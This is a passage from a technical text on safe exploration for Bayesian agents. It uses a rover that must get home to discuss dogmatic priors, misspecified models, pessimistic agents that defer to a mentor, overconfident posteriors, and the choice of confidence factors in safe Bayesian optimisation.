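Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct the extreme case, the dogmatic prior. They study AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior gives positive probability to every computable environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, however poor, and any such prior ξ, they define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates from π. The dogmatic prior mixes the two, with weight 1/(1 + ε) on ν and ε/(1 +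 ε) on ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that departing from π will be punished forever, and it will keep following π even if it expects π to earn only 0.02.

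The agent may still learn to predict the results of its own policy perfectly. Leike and Hutter extend the argument to Bayesian agents in general, except in ergodic MDPs when the agent looks far enough ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016 thesis) adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a punishing copy, so the class of environments no longer has to contain the mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another version for agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Such an agent may take its deviation alone as strong evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe.

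A rover that is 99 per cent sure a safe plateau is a trap will stay away and never find out that the plateau is safe. This error wastes an opportunity but doesn't endanger the rover. The opposite error, believing that the rover can leave a crater floor when it can't, is dangerous, and observations from the rim may never correct it.

More exploration is the usual remedy, but Leike and Hutter warn that one such method requires the agent to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The correction must therefore come from information the rover can get safely, such as orbital images or other rovers' records.

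### Default priors and priors learned from other environments

Designers often choose a prior because it is convenient. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) examines one such choice, the usual Gaussian prior in deep Q-learning, where a neural network estimates the value of each action and the belief is about the network's weights. In networks trained on 18 environments, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, and a Laplace distribution fitted them much better.

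They also found a "cold posterior effect", in which artificially narrowing the posterior improved agents' scores, although this shouldn't help when the prior and likelihood are right. Switching to a Laplace prior improved the scores of agents with the unaltered posterior. A prior fitted to weights from other environments improved them further and nearly closed the gap to the narrowed posterior in three test games.

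The likelihood was also wrong, since statistical tests rejected both a normal and a logistic distribution for the prediction errors in every environment. Yet agents that used an error distribution fitted to each game did much worse than agents with only the learned prior, possibly because the fitted distribution's sharp peak made training harder.

These experiments measured reward, not safety. A designer shouldn't calculate delta from a posterior that was narrowed to raise the score, because that posterior understates the uncertainty. But van der Vaart and colleagues fitted their learned prior on some environments and tested it on others, which is also a good way to build a prior for a return guarantee.

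Simchowitz and colleagues analyse a similar procedure, in which an agent explores several environments to estimate the prior and then uses that estimate in new ones. In their simulations, estimating higher moments of the prior as well as averages helped. For the two routes home, this would mean estimating how often both are impassable at the same site. They warn that estimating a prior may be much harder in general decision problems than in the simple ones they tested.

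### Checking the prior against existing records

A prior predictive check compares real data with data simulated from the prior. The designer chooses quantities that affect return, draws many environments from the prior, simulates data from each, and checks where the real values of those quantities fall in the simulated range.

To test the prior on fatal moves, suppose a fleet's records contain 50 attempts, five of them fatal. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, the probability of five or more fatal moves in 50 is about 0.4 per cent, which is a strong reason to reject the prior. The records have to include the rovers that never came back. A log from survivors alone would show no fatal moves, and the probability of 50 safe moves in a row under this prior is 66 per cent, so that log would give no reason to reject it.

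The designer should count the sites where both routes are impassable. In a survey of 30 sites, the probability of finding two or more such sites is about 4 per cent if the blockages are independent and 82 per cent if they share a cause.

The records used to test the prior must not be ones used to build it. The test also covers only what somebody has recorded, so a prior that predicts slopes well may still be wrong about the soil on a crater floor.

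### Trials in held-out environments

The next step is to run the complete system in real or high-fidelity simulated environments that were not used to design it. Each trial should include everything the rover will do on a mission, from taking photographs to replanning, and should end with a call to return. If the call can come at any time, it should come at the worst moment in some trials.

The arithmetic is the same as for environments sampled from the belief. To support a failure rate below x at 95 per cent confidence, the number N of independent trials without a failure must satisfy

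N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − x).

If no trial fails, this requires 59 environments for a failure rate below 5 per cent and 299 for a rate below 1 per cent. If some trials fail, the test needs more environments, and the binomial distribution gives the number.

| Failures | Environments needed for a rate below 5% | Environments needed for a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

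The designer should set the number of trials and the permitted number of failures before testing, because extending a test after each failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass. Requiring no failures can also reject a good system. One with a true failure rate of 1 per cent completes 59 trials without a failure only 55 per cent of the time, so it may be better to plan for 93 trials and allow at most one failure.

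These are numbers of environments, not trips. Fifty-nine trips in one crater give good evidence about that crater but almost none about how many other craters are traps. The test environments must also be a random sample of the kind the rover will face. If they come from a simulator, the result applies to the simulator, and any feature missing from both the simulator and the prior remains untested.

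The designer can learn more by comparing the failures with the probabilities computed before each trial. If the rover computed a 2 per cent failure probability in each of 200 environments, about four failures should occur. Twelve failures would have a probability of less than one in a thousand if the computed probabilities were right, even though a 6 per cent failure rate might not look alarming on its own.

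### When only one environment exists

Trials at only one site can't establish a failure rate across sites, no matter how many are run. Similar sites can serve as a test population, but the designer has to argue that they resemble the real site in the ways that affect return. Tests on many slopes within the site can check the rover's model of wheel slip, as long as the rover can safely undo each test. The slopes don't count as separate environments, because they may share the same soil.

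The designer can also work out how wrong the prior would have to be before the guarantee fails. The two routes meet a delta of 0.05 for any correlation up to 0.44, which leaves some margin. For the five risky moves, a known fatality rate of 1.03 per cent would break the requirement, so a prior with a mean of 1 per cent leaves almost no margin. Any money for surveys should therefore go to the risky moves first.

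If too much uncertainty remains, a human can decide on the moves that have no precedent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a 2020 paper, describes an idealised Bayesian agent that judges its options by a worst-case estimate over several world-models and can ask a mentor to act in its place. For a suitably defined class of events, the designer can set the degree of pessimism so that, with probability as close to one as required, the agent never causes an event of that kind unless the mentor has already caused one. The agent's computations may be intractable, but an operator can apply the same rule to a rover by requiring human approval before it enters any type of terrain from which no rover has yet returned.

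## Traps that the model leaves out

Updating on data cannot add a trap that the belief leaves out, although testing the prior can correct the probability of a trap that the belief already contains. Bayes' rule multiplies an environment's prior probability by the probability of the data in that environment, so a prior of zero gives a posterior of zero, however well the environment explains the data. The return probability under the belief weights environments by these same probabilities, so an environment with zero probability has no effect on the guarantee.

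For example, suppose a rover's belief assigns probability 0.96 to a crater it can always leave and 0.04 to one with a ledge it can't climb. The real crater is full of deep dust that traps any rover that drives in, but the belief doesn't include this possibility. On the rim, three readings show the wheels sinking. Each reading has probability 0.9 near deep dust and 0.01 in either of the modelled craters. Because the readings are equally unlikely in both modelled craters, their probabilities stay at 0.96 and 0.04, and with delta = 0.05 the rover drives in. If the prior had given the dust a probability of only 0.001, that probability would have risen to 0.08 after the first reading, 0.89 after the second and 0.999 after the third.

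An agent can also reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero while it is learning. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proposes an algorithm that permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off h. If the agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, the chance that the true one ever falls below the cut-off is at most N × h. With 100 hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.0001, the chance of discarding the true one is therefore at most 1 per cent.

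If every environment in the belief gives the observed data probability zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) leaves the update undefined in this case. For a rover this is the lucky case, because it proves that the model is wrong while the rover may still be able to turn back. The software should stop exploring and alert the operator. Adding a tiny constant to every probability avoids the division by zero, but it also removes this sign that the model is wrong.

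### How a trap gets left out

A model that records only the rover's square leaves out its battery charge. Suppose the rover has climbed out of a shallow crater 50 times, always with a full charge. A uniform prior then gives the next climb a 51/52 chance of success, or 98 per cent. If the rover drives in with too little charge for the climb, the real chance is zero, but the 50 earlier climbs provide no evidence of this. Temperature causes the same problem if the motors lose power in the cold.

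A model may also treat two real states as one. Suppose firm ground and a thin crust over dust look the same to the camera, and 5 per cent of apparently flat squares are crust, where a rover gets stuck permanently. A model with a single "flat" state learns from first attempts that driving off such a square works 95 per cent of the time. It treats each further attempt as independent, so it puts the probability of three failures in a row at 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, when the real probability is 1 in 20.

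Esponda and Pouzo analyse a mistake of this kind in pricing. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the seller believes that only the price matters. So the seller learns one sale probability for each price, averaged over the mix of good and bad periods that its own prices produced. The seller may end up charging too much or, more surprisingly, too little.

A model with fixed transition probabilities cannot represent changes in those probabilities over time. For example, dust may drift across the only road home after 200 safe crossings have brought the model's probability that the road is passable close to 1. More data from before the change make the error worse, because each safe crossing raises that probability further.

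The designer can also rule out a transition directly, for instance by assuming that the rover may slide but never tip over. The default Dirichlet prior makes the opposite error by assuming that every transition is possible, which rules out all traps.

### What a belief over wrong models learns

A posterior can become very confident even when every environment in it is wrong. Berk proved that, for independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes this result and gives conditions under which it also holds for data with complicated dependencies.

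An exploring agent chooses its own data, and Esponda and Pouzo cover this case. Let P be the true transition probabilities, Pᵢ those of environment i, and m(s, a) the share of steps on which the agent takes action a in state s. The distance from the truth is

K(i) = Σ m(s, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ln [P(s′ | s, a) / Pᵢ(s′ | s, a)],

where the outer sum runs over states and actions and the inner one over next states. If the shares m settle down in the long run, then under mild conditions on the model the posterior concentrates on the environments with the smallest K.

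This formula gives zero weight to any action the rover never takes. An environment that matches the truth on every action taken therefore has K = 0, whatever it predicts about the other actions. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) likewise concludes that the experience of players in a game doesn't restrict their beliefs about actions they don't take, beyond what the model class already imposes.

The closest environment can be the one that is wrong about the trap. Suppose the wheels spin on 30 per cent of moves along the rim, and the crater floor is a trap. The belief contains two environments:

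- In environment A, the wheels spin on 25 per cent of moves and the floor is safe.
- In environment B, they spin on 40 per cent of moves and the floor is a trap.

The relative entropy per move is 0.0064 for A and 0.0216 for B. After 500 moves with 150 spins, the data are e^(500 × 0.0152), or about 2,000, times as likely under A as under B. Even if B's probability started at 90 per cent, it is now below half a per cent, and the rover drives down.

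Environment A predicts every ordinary move to within five percentage points. A predictive check would still give some reason to doubt A, since 150 or more spins have a probability of less than 1 per cent under A. But the check would only indicate a problem with wheel slip, so a model with the right slip rate and the same mistake about the crater floor would pass.

These results hold in the long run, but a trap can end the data before then. If each move a rover makes has a 0.001 chance of breaking an axle, a model in which axles never break has infinite relative entropy, and enough data would eventually rule it out. Yet a rover still running after 500 moves has seen no break, so its data favour that model over the true one by 1/0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.6 to 1.

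### Two environments that differ in one untried action

No prior or learning rule removes the problem completely. Take two environments, S and T, with the same transition probabilities everywhere except for one action in one state, which the rover has never tried. In S the action is harmless, and in T it leads into a trap. No learner can be safe in both and still be likely to try the action:

1. Until the rover takes the action, its observations have the same distribution in S and T.
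2. Its choices depend only on those observations and perhaps on random numbers. The probability p that it ever takes the action is therefore the same in both environments.
3. In T, a rover that takes the action does not return, so its failure probability is at least p.
4. If the failure probability in T may be at most 0.05, then p is at most 0.05. In S, where the action is harmless, the rover also tries it in at most 5 per cent of runs.

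The argument holds however much memory or computing power the rover has, and however much it drives elsewhere. It also extends to many actions. For example, any one of 20 untried actions could be the trap. A rover that keeps its failure probability within 5 per cent in each of the 20 corresponding environments will then try, on average, at most one of those actions in the environment where all of them are harmless.

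A belief-relative guarantee weights S and T by their prior probabilities. As in the earlier trap world, a rover that gives T a probability below delta may take the action with probability 1, even if T is the true environment. If the rover gives T probability zero, the requirement places no limit on p, however small delta is.

Observations made before the rover acts do help if their distribution differs between S and T. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is d, the rover's probability of taking the action can be up to d higher in S than in T. In the earlier camera example, the photographs had d = 0.45, and the rover drove down with probability 0.95 in the open world and 0.5 in the trap world, which is the largest gap possible for that d.

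Kosoy gives a version with no safe option. In one environment, action a earns a reward of 1 each time, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other environment, a and b swap roles. Whatever rule the agent uses to choose its first action, in at least one environment it has a probability of at least one half of choosing the action that leads to the zero-reward state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

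Kosoy defines a trap as something that, once the agent is in it, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. By that definition, a crater floor rich in minerals may not be a trap even if the rover can never leave it. A rover at home is also better placed than Kosoy's agent, because it can stay there. It is then safe in both S and T but never learns which one it is in.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues about agents that become optimal in every computable environment uses the same construction, with a paradise in place of the trap. Suppose such an agent keeps getting the chance to follow some course of action but does so only n times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until attempt n + 1 and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the one with the paradise, it would keep passing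 up a reward that is better by a fixed margin, which contradicts its guarantee. The agent must therefore try everything again and again. If a course of action is fatal with probability at least 0.001 per attempt, the agent's chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is at most 0.7 per cent, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

An ordinary Bayesian agent makes no such promise and can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability one half to that time never coming. The agent explores early in its life, but after a failed attempt at step 100 it is 99 per cent sure that the second action will never give a reward, and another attempt is no longer worth giving up the 0.5. A rover with a return guarantee likewise has to give up the promise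 of eventually finding the best policy everywhere.

### Reserving probability for the unknown

The simplest precaution is to set aside some probability for traps that nobody has described. Suppose the designer allows a 1 per cent chance that each new kind of action leads into one. If delta is 0.05, then by Boole's inequality five new kinds of action use up all of it, leaving nothing for the risks that the model describes. With three new kinds, the planner has to keep the modelled risk within 0.02.

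Bayes' rule can update this reserve only if the designer specifies what the reserve predicts. One way is to give each environment in the belief a twin that behaves identically until the rover takes the new action, after which the rover can never return. Until then, the twin and the original predict the same data, so the ratio of the twin's weight to the original's stays at 1 to 99 however long the rover explores elsewhere. Once the rover has taken the action and come home, the twin's probability falls to zero. Surviving the action doesn't rule out the twin, because the way back may still be closed.

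The designer should count the risk of every new kind of action toward the original delta. If the designer instead allowed a new delta after each successful return, the risks would add up, as they did with the fifty patches of dust.

This method no longer requires the model to describe the trap, but it depends on two other assumptions. First, the reserve must be at least as large as the real frequency of unknown traps. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that this frequency is below 1 per cent would take trials of 299 new kinds of action without a loss. A designer without records on that scale is relying on judgement. Second, the list of kinds must separate dangerous actions from familiar ones. If all uphill driving counts as one familiar kind, the rover incurs no penalty for driving uphill on a low battery.

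### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a similar twin to prove a guarantee that holds in the true environment. Their agent selects the environments with the highest posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these environments. At any step it may instead let a mentor act. It always does this if the worst-case reward is zero for every policy. Otherwise, the probability that it lets the mentor act increases with how much the mentor might gain.

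Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the rover driving onto the crater floor. The twin of the true environment behaves identically until E happens and then pays zero reward forever. The proof has three steps:

1. Until E happens, the true environment and its twin predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.
2. The posterior probability of the true environment rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c.
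3. While the twin's probability exceeds 1 − β, the set of environments that the agent considers must include it. Any action that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either chooses another action or lets the mentor act.

If the twin has prior probability w, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 1 − 10⁻⁸ to keep this bound at or below 1 per cent.

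The designer doesn't have to know about E, but both the true environment and its twin must be in the model class. Cohen and Hutter arrange this by including every environment that a program can simulate within given limits on time and memory. If every model in a rover's class leaves out the battery, the class doesn't contain the true environment and the theorem doesn't apply. Even with the right class, the bound is useful only if w isn't too small. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over.

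The agent also avoids harmless new events, such as driving onto a safe plateau for the first time. As β approaches one, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero. The mentor must therefore do the exploring without causing the disaster.

The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, and in the long run the agent picks the better action more than half the time. Its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long this takes.

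### Asking a mentor

A mentor can settle the choice between S and T because a knowledgeable mentor behaves differently in the two. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that even when the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe, a learner in general either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. To ask less often safely, the learner needs a reliable way to apply the mentor's answers to situations it hasn't asked about.

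Kosoy's delegative learning uses a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent regularly samples a hypothesis from its belief and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent acts, and if not, it delegates the step to the advisor and watches what happens.

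In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and it must take a best long-term action with a probability above some fixed ε. An agent can therefore learn from what the advisor does and what it avoids. If the advisor drives down into the crater, driving down is safe. If driving down is the best action and ε is 0.05, the chance that the advisor avoids it 90 times in a row is below 1 per cent.

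Under these conditions, the agent can enter a trap in Kosoy's sense only after it discards the true hypothesis, and the probability that it does so is at most N × h. This bound holds in the true environment, provided that the list contains that environment together with a correct description of the advisor.

Kosoy's bound on regret grows as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, and the bound on the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long makes the regret bound 1,000 times as large but the delegation bound only 10 times as large. Both bounds also contain a factor of about N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor is more than 30,000.

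*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between states. Its agent predicts what the mentor would do, then checks whether the mentor has already chosen that action in a nearby state. If not, it asks the mentor. Over T steps in a state space with n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, so the share of steps on which the agent asks tends to zero, though very slowly when n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shares are as follows.

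| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share of steps, T = 1 million | Share of steps, T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 39% |

Regret here is the shortfall from the mentor's reward, so the mentor needn't be optimal. But if the mentor would strand the rover, the agent may strand it too without incurring regret.

The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn, but it needs no prior over environments. It must also observe the full state and measure distances between states exactly. Finally, the mentor's answers must carry over to similar states, meaning that using the action the mentor gave for a state at distance x can change the probabilities of what happens next by at most L × x, for some constant L.

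A poor description of the state can break this last condition. In the paper's example of spots on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a description based on size alone wrongly treats spots of 3 and 3.1 mm as similar. A rover that can climb at most 5 degrees has the same problem with slopes of 4.9 and 5.1 degrees. If the state leaves out the battery, a climb with a full charge and one with a nearly empty battery are at distance zero, so the rover has no reason to ask before a climb that will strand it.

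All these guarantees rely on a mentor who acts in the agent's place. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if we would trust them never to carry it out. An operator who only approves or rejects the rover's plans therefore offers weaker protection than one who takes over the driving.

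## Posteriors that are too confident

Even when a reasonable prior gives the trap positive probability, the posterior can give it too little. This happens when the inference overstates the evidence against the trap. The computed failure probability then falls below delta, and the planner accepts a policy that it would reject if the posterior were computed exactly.

### How inference loses uncertainty

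One common mistake is to count dependent observations as independent. In the earlier camera example, a photograph without a shadow lowers the probability of the trap world from 0.04 to 0.021. Suppose the rover takes five frames of the same slope in the same light, and every frame repeats the first, so that together they carry the information of one photograph. If the software multiplies their likelihoods as though they were independent, the probability of the trap world drops to 0.0017. With delta = 0.01, the rover then drives down, although it should stay at home because the correct probability, 0.021, is above delta.

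Weak dependence also matters when there are many readings. If each of n readings has variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For 100 readings with ρ = 0.1, this is 10.9 times the variance under independence. A 95 per cent interval computed assuming independence then covers the truth only about 45 per cent of the time.

Exact inference is often too slow, so software replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. Mean-field variational inference, for example, uses the closest distribution in which all the unknowns are independent. Suppose wheel grip and motor strength have a normal posterior with correlation 0.9. The method gives each a standard deviation √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 times the correct one, so its 95 per cent interval for each contains only 61 per cent of the exact posterior probability.

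Software also fits settings called hyperparameters, such as the noise level, to the data and then treats them as known. If a designer fits the noise level to three normally distributed readings by maximum likelihood, a nominal 95 per cent interval for the mean contains the true mean about 75 per cent of the time. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, mentions safety violations from wrong hyperparameters and says it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

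All these errors can occur even when the model class contains the true environment. If it doesn't, the posterior can also concentrate on the environment in the class that is closest to the true one.

### Lost agents and missing reports

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. It can correct a rover's forecasts of wheel slip but not of fatal moves, because a single rover can make at most one fatal move.

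Pooling data from many rovers helps only if the data include the losses. Suppose 100 rovers each attempt ten moves, every move is fatal with probability 0.02, and logs are recovered only from the rovers that return. About 82 return, with 820 safe moves and no fatal ones. Starting from a uniform prior, the belief about the fatality rate becomes Beta(1, 821), which gives a failure probability of 2.4 per cent for a trip of 20 moves, while the true probability is 33 per cent. With 1,000 rovers, the computed probability falls to about 0.24 per cent, but the true one doesn't change.

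The designer can correct much of this by counting launches. If 82 of 100 rovers survived ten moves, the fatality rate per move is about 1 − 0.82^(1/10), or 0.0196. Some silent rovers may only have a broken radio, so counting them all as lost gives a cautious estimate that may be too high.

But the launch count doesn't show which moves were fatal. If every loss happened on one type of slope, the belief needs to account for that. A rover should therefore transmit its position and intended action before each risky move, so that if it stops transmitting, the operator knows where it was and what it was attempting.

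### Searching for a policy that passes

A planner that searches for policies that pass the return test tends to find ones it overestimates. Suppose 20 policies all have a true return probability of 0.90, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 0.03. Each policy has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing a 0.95 threshold, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.9522²⁰, or about 62 per cent. The highest of the 20 estimates averages about 0.956. With 100 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 99 per cent.

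This is the optimizer's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. For return probabilities, the inequality implies that, on average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest average estimate. So even if the estimates for every policy are right on average, the estimate for the policy the planner picks can be too high.

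An exact posterior with the right prior and likelihood avoids this bias, because the planner's choice depends only on data the posterior already takes into account. Such a posterior pulls high estimates down. Suppose true return probabilities vary between policies with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03, the same as the estimation error. The posterior mean then lies halfway between 0.90 and the raw estimate. A raw estimate of 0.96 becomes 0.93, and a policy would need a raw estimate of 1.00 to reach the 0.95 threshold. But if the designer's prior wrongly gives the policies a standard deviation of 0.10, the raw 0.96 becomes 0.955 and the policy passes.

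An approximate or misspecified posterior has errors that differ between policies, and the search favours policies whose returns are overestimated. If the belief assigns too high a probability to a patch of sand being firm, routes across the sand look safest. New samples from the same belief repeat the error, so testing the chosen policy on them doesn't reveal it. *Valuing Winners* shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. For a return guarantee, the policy must be good and the return stated for it must also be right.

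### Gaussian-process intervals and the factor of 2

The clearest measurements of overconfidence come from safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm looks for the best input to an unknown function while trying to avoid inputs whose value is below a safety threshold. For example, the input might be a robot controller's settings, and the value the robot's performance with those settings. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a few safe inputs and tries a new one only if a lower bound on its value is above the threshold.

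The bound comes from a Gaussian process, a belief over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and its length scale controls how quickly the covariance fades with distance. After some measurements, the belief about the value f(x) has mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The interval is

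μ(x) ± β × σ(x).

If the Gaussian process is right, the interval within β = 2 posterior standard deviations of the mean contains f(x) with about 95 per cent probability at any one input x. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) stress in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that the model is generally misspecified, so this coverage is not guaranteed.

SafeOpt needs a stronger property. Its guarantee concerns one fixed function, and the intervals must hold at every input and every step together, with probability at least 1 − eta over the measurement noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss factors that achieve this, such as

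β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/eta)).

Here B is an upper bound on the norm of f, R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, I is the identity matrix and K is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs measured so far.

The norm measures how much a function varies compared with what the kernel makes easy. If f is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, with f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is the sum of αᵢ × αⱼ × k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j, including i = j. With k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 10 has norm 10. If a second bump of height −10 is added close by, with a kernel value of 0.9 between the two centres, the bumps nearly cancel. The function's values at the centres are then only 1 and −1, but its norm is √20, or about 4.5. A designer therefore can't infer the norm from the function's typical values. Fiedler and colleagues know of no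 way to derive a numerical bound on the norm from realistic prior knowledge in non-trivial cases.

Under this formula, a function with norm 10 needs a β of at least 10, because the second term of β is never negative. Published implementations set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms used such unsupported values, usually 2. SafeMDP also used 2.

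To test the factor of 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10. For each, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and checked whether the whole function lay inside the intervals. Part of the function lay outside in an average of 2727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3882 across functions. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 4450, so most functions must have had violations in almost none or almost all of their data sets.

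Some violations are unsurprising, since a factor of 2 gives 95 per cent coverage only for each input individually, and the measurements covered just a quarter of the range checked. But a safe explorer needs bounds that hold in places it hasn't yet visited.

They then ran SafeOpt itself. On one function, the factor of 2 led to 2862 unsafe runs in 10,000, meaning runs that tried at least one input whose value was below the threshold. The formula for β, with eta = 0.01 and the correct norm of 10, led to none. With the norm understated as 2.5, it led to 1338, although eta allows only about 100. Of the 100 functions tested, this one was the worst for both settings that led to unsafe runs.

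| Safety test | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz bound only | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

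Final performance is the value of the input the algorithm rates best, on a scale where the threshold is 0 and the function's maximum is 100 per cent. In the second row, an average of 0.86 per cent of runs were unsafe across functions, which is within the 1 per cent allowed, but on one function more than 13 per cent were unsafe. A designer who looked only at the average would have accepted a bound that fails badly in one environment. Choosing a very high norm to be safe isn't a good solution either, because doubling the correct norm left two thirds of runs unable to start.

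These figures show that a safety test can approve unsafe actions when its intervals are too narrow, and a return planner that uses such intervals for slopes has the same weakness. They don't estimate how often a rover would be stranded, because they concern unsafe function values. No agent in the experiments had to get home, and an unsafe value didn't end the run.

### Alternatives to a guessed norm

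Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety test. Their algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the function can change with distance, and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring y at x, it treats x′ as safe if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ threshold.

For example, with a measured value of 5, E = 0.5, L = 2 per metre and a threshold of 1, every point within 1.75 metres is certain to be safe if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process is only used to choose which safe input to try next, so overconfidence can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one.

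In the experiments, L was set 10 per cent above the true function's steepest slope, which a real designer wouldn't know. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the Lipschitz constant and noise limit are usually unknown too. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest taking L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations. For a rover, the Lipschitz limit should apply to terrain height rather than return probability, which can jump from 1 to 0 when a slope passes 5 degrees.

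Another approach estimates the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and uses one of the highest norms among them as the bound. It also estimates norms separately in small regions, because functions often vary most where the system is unsafe. For example, if a controller setting multiplies a system's state by 0.9999 at each step, the state settles down, but at 1.0001 it grows without limit.

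In a test on 200 functions, the estimated norm was too low for only two. The settings allowed a 10 per cent chance of this error and a 1 per cent chance of misleading noise, so safety was guaranteed with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, and this guarantee held only with 99 per cent confidence. The theorem also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues concede that this imposes a prior on the true function and essentially makes the method Bayesian. The method removes the need to guess a norm, but the designer still has to test this prior.

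Researchers are still working on both parts of the factor. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) covers estimating the norm, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives intervals for more general kinds of noise. But in September 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* described the usual bounds as often conservative and said they depend on the correct kernel and a known or estimated norm.

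Zhang and colleagues drop all assumptions about the safety function and use conformal prediction, which corrects intervals according to their past errors. Their algorithm keeps a running score that rises after an unsafe trial and falls slightly after a safe one. A score of 0.5 gives β = 0.67, a score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96, and a score of 1 or more makes β infinite, which restricts the algorithm to its initial safe inputs. The share of unsafe trials is certain to stay within a chosen limit if the algorithm observes safety without noise, and stays within that limit with a chosen probability if the observations are noisy.

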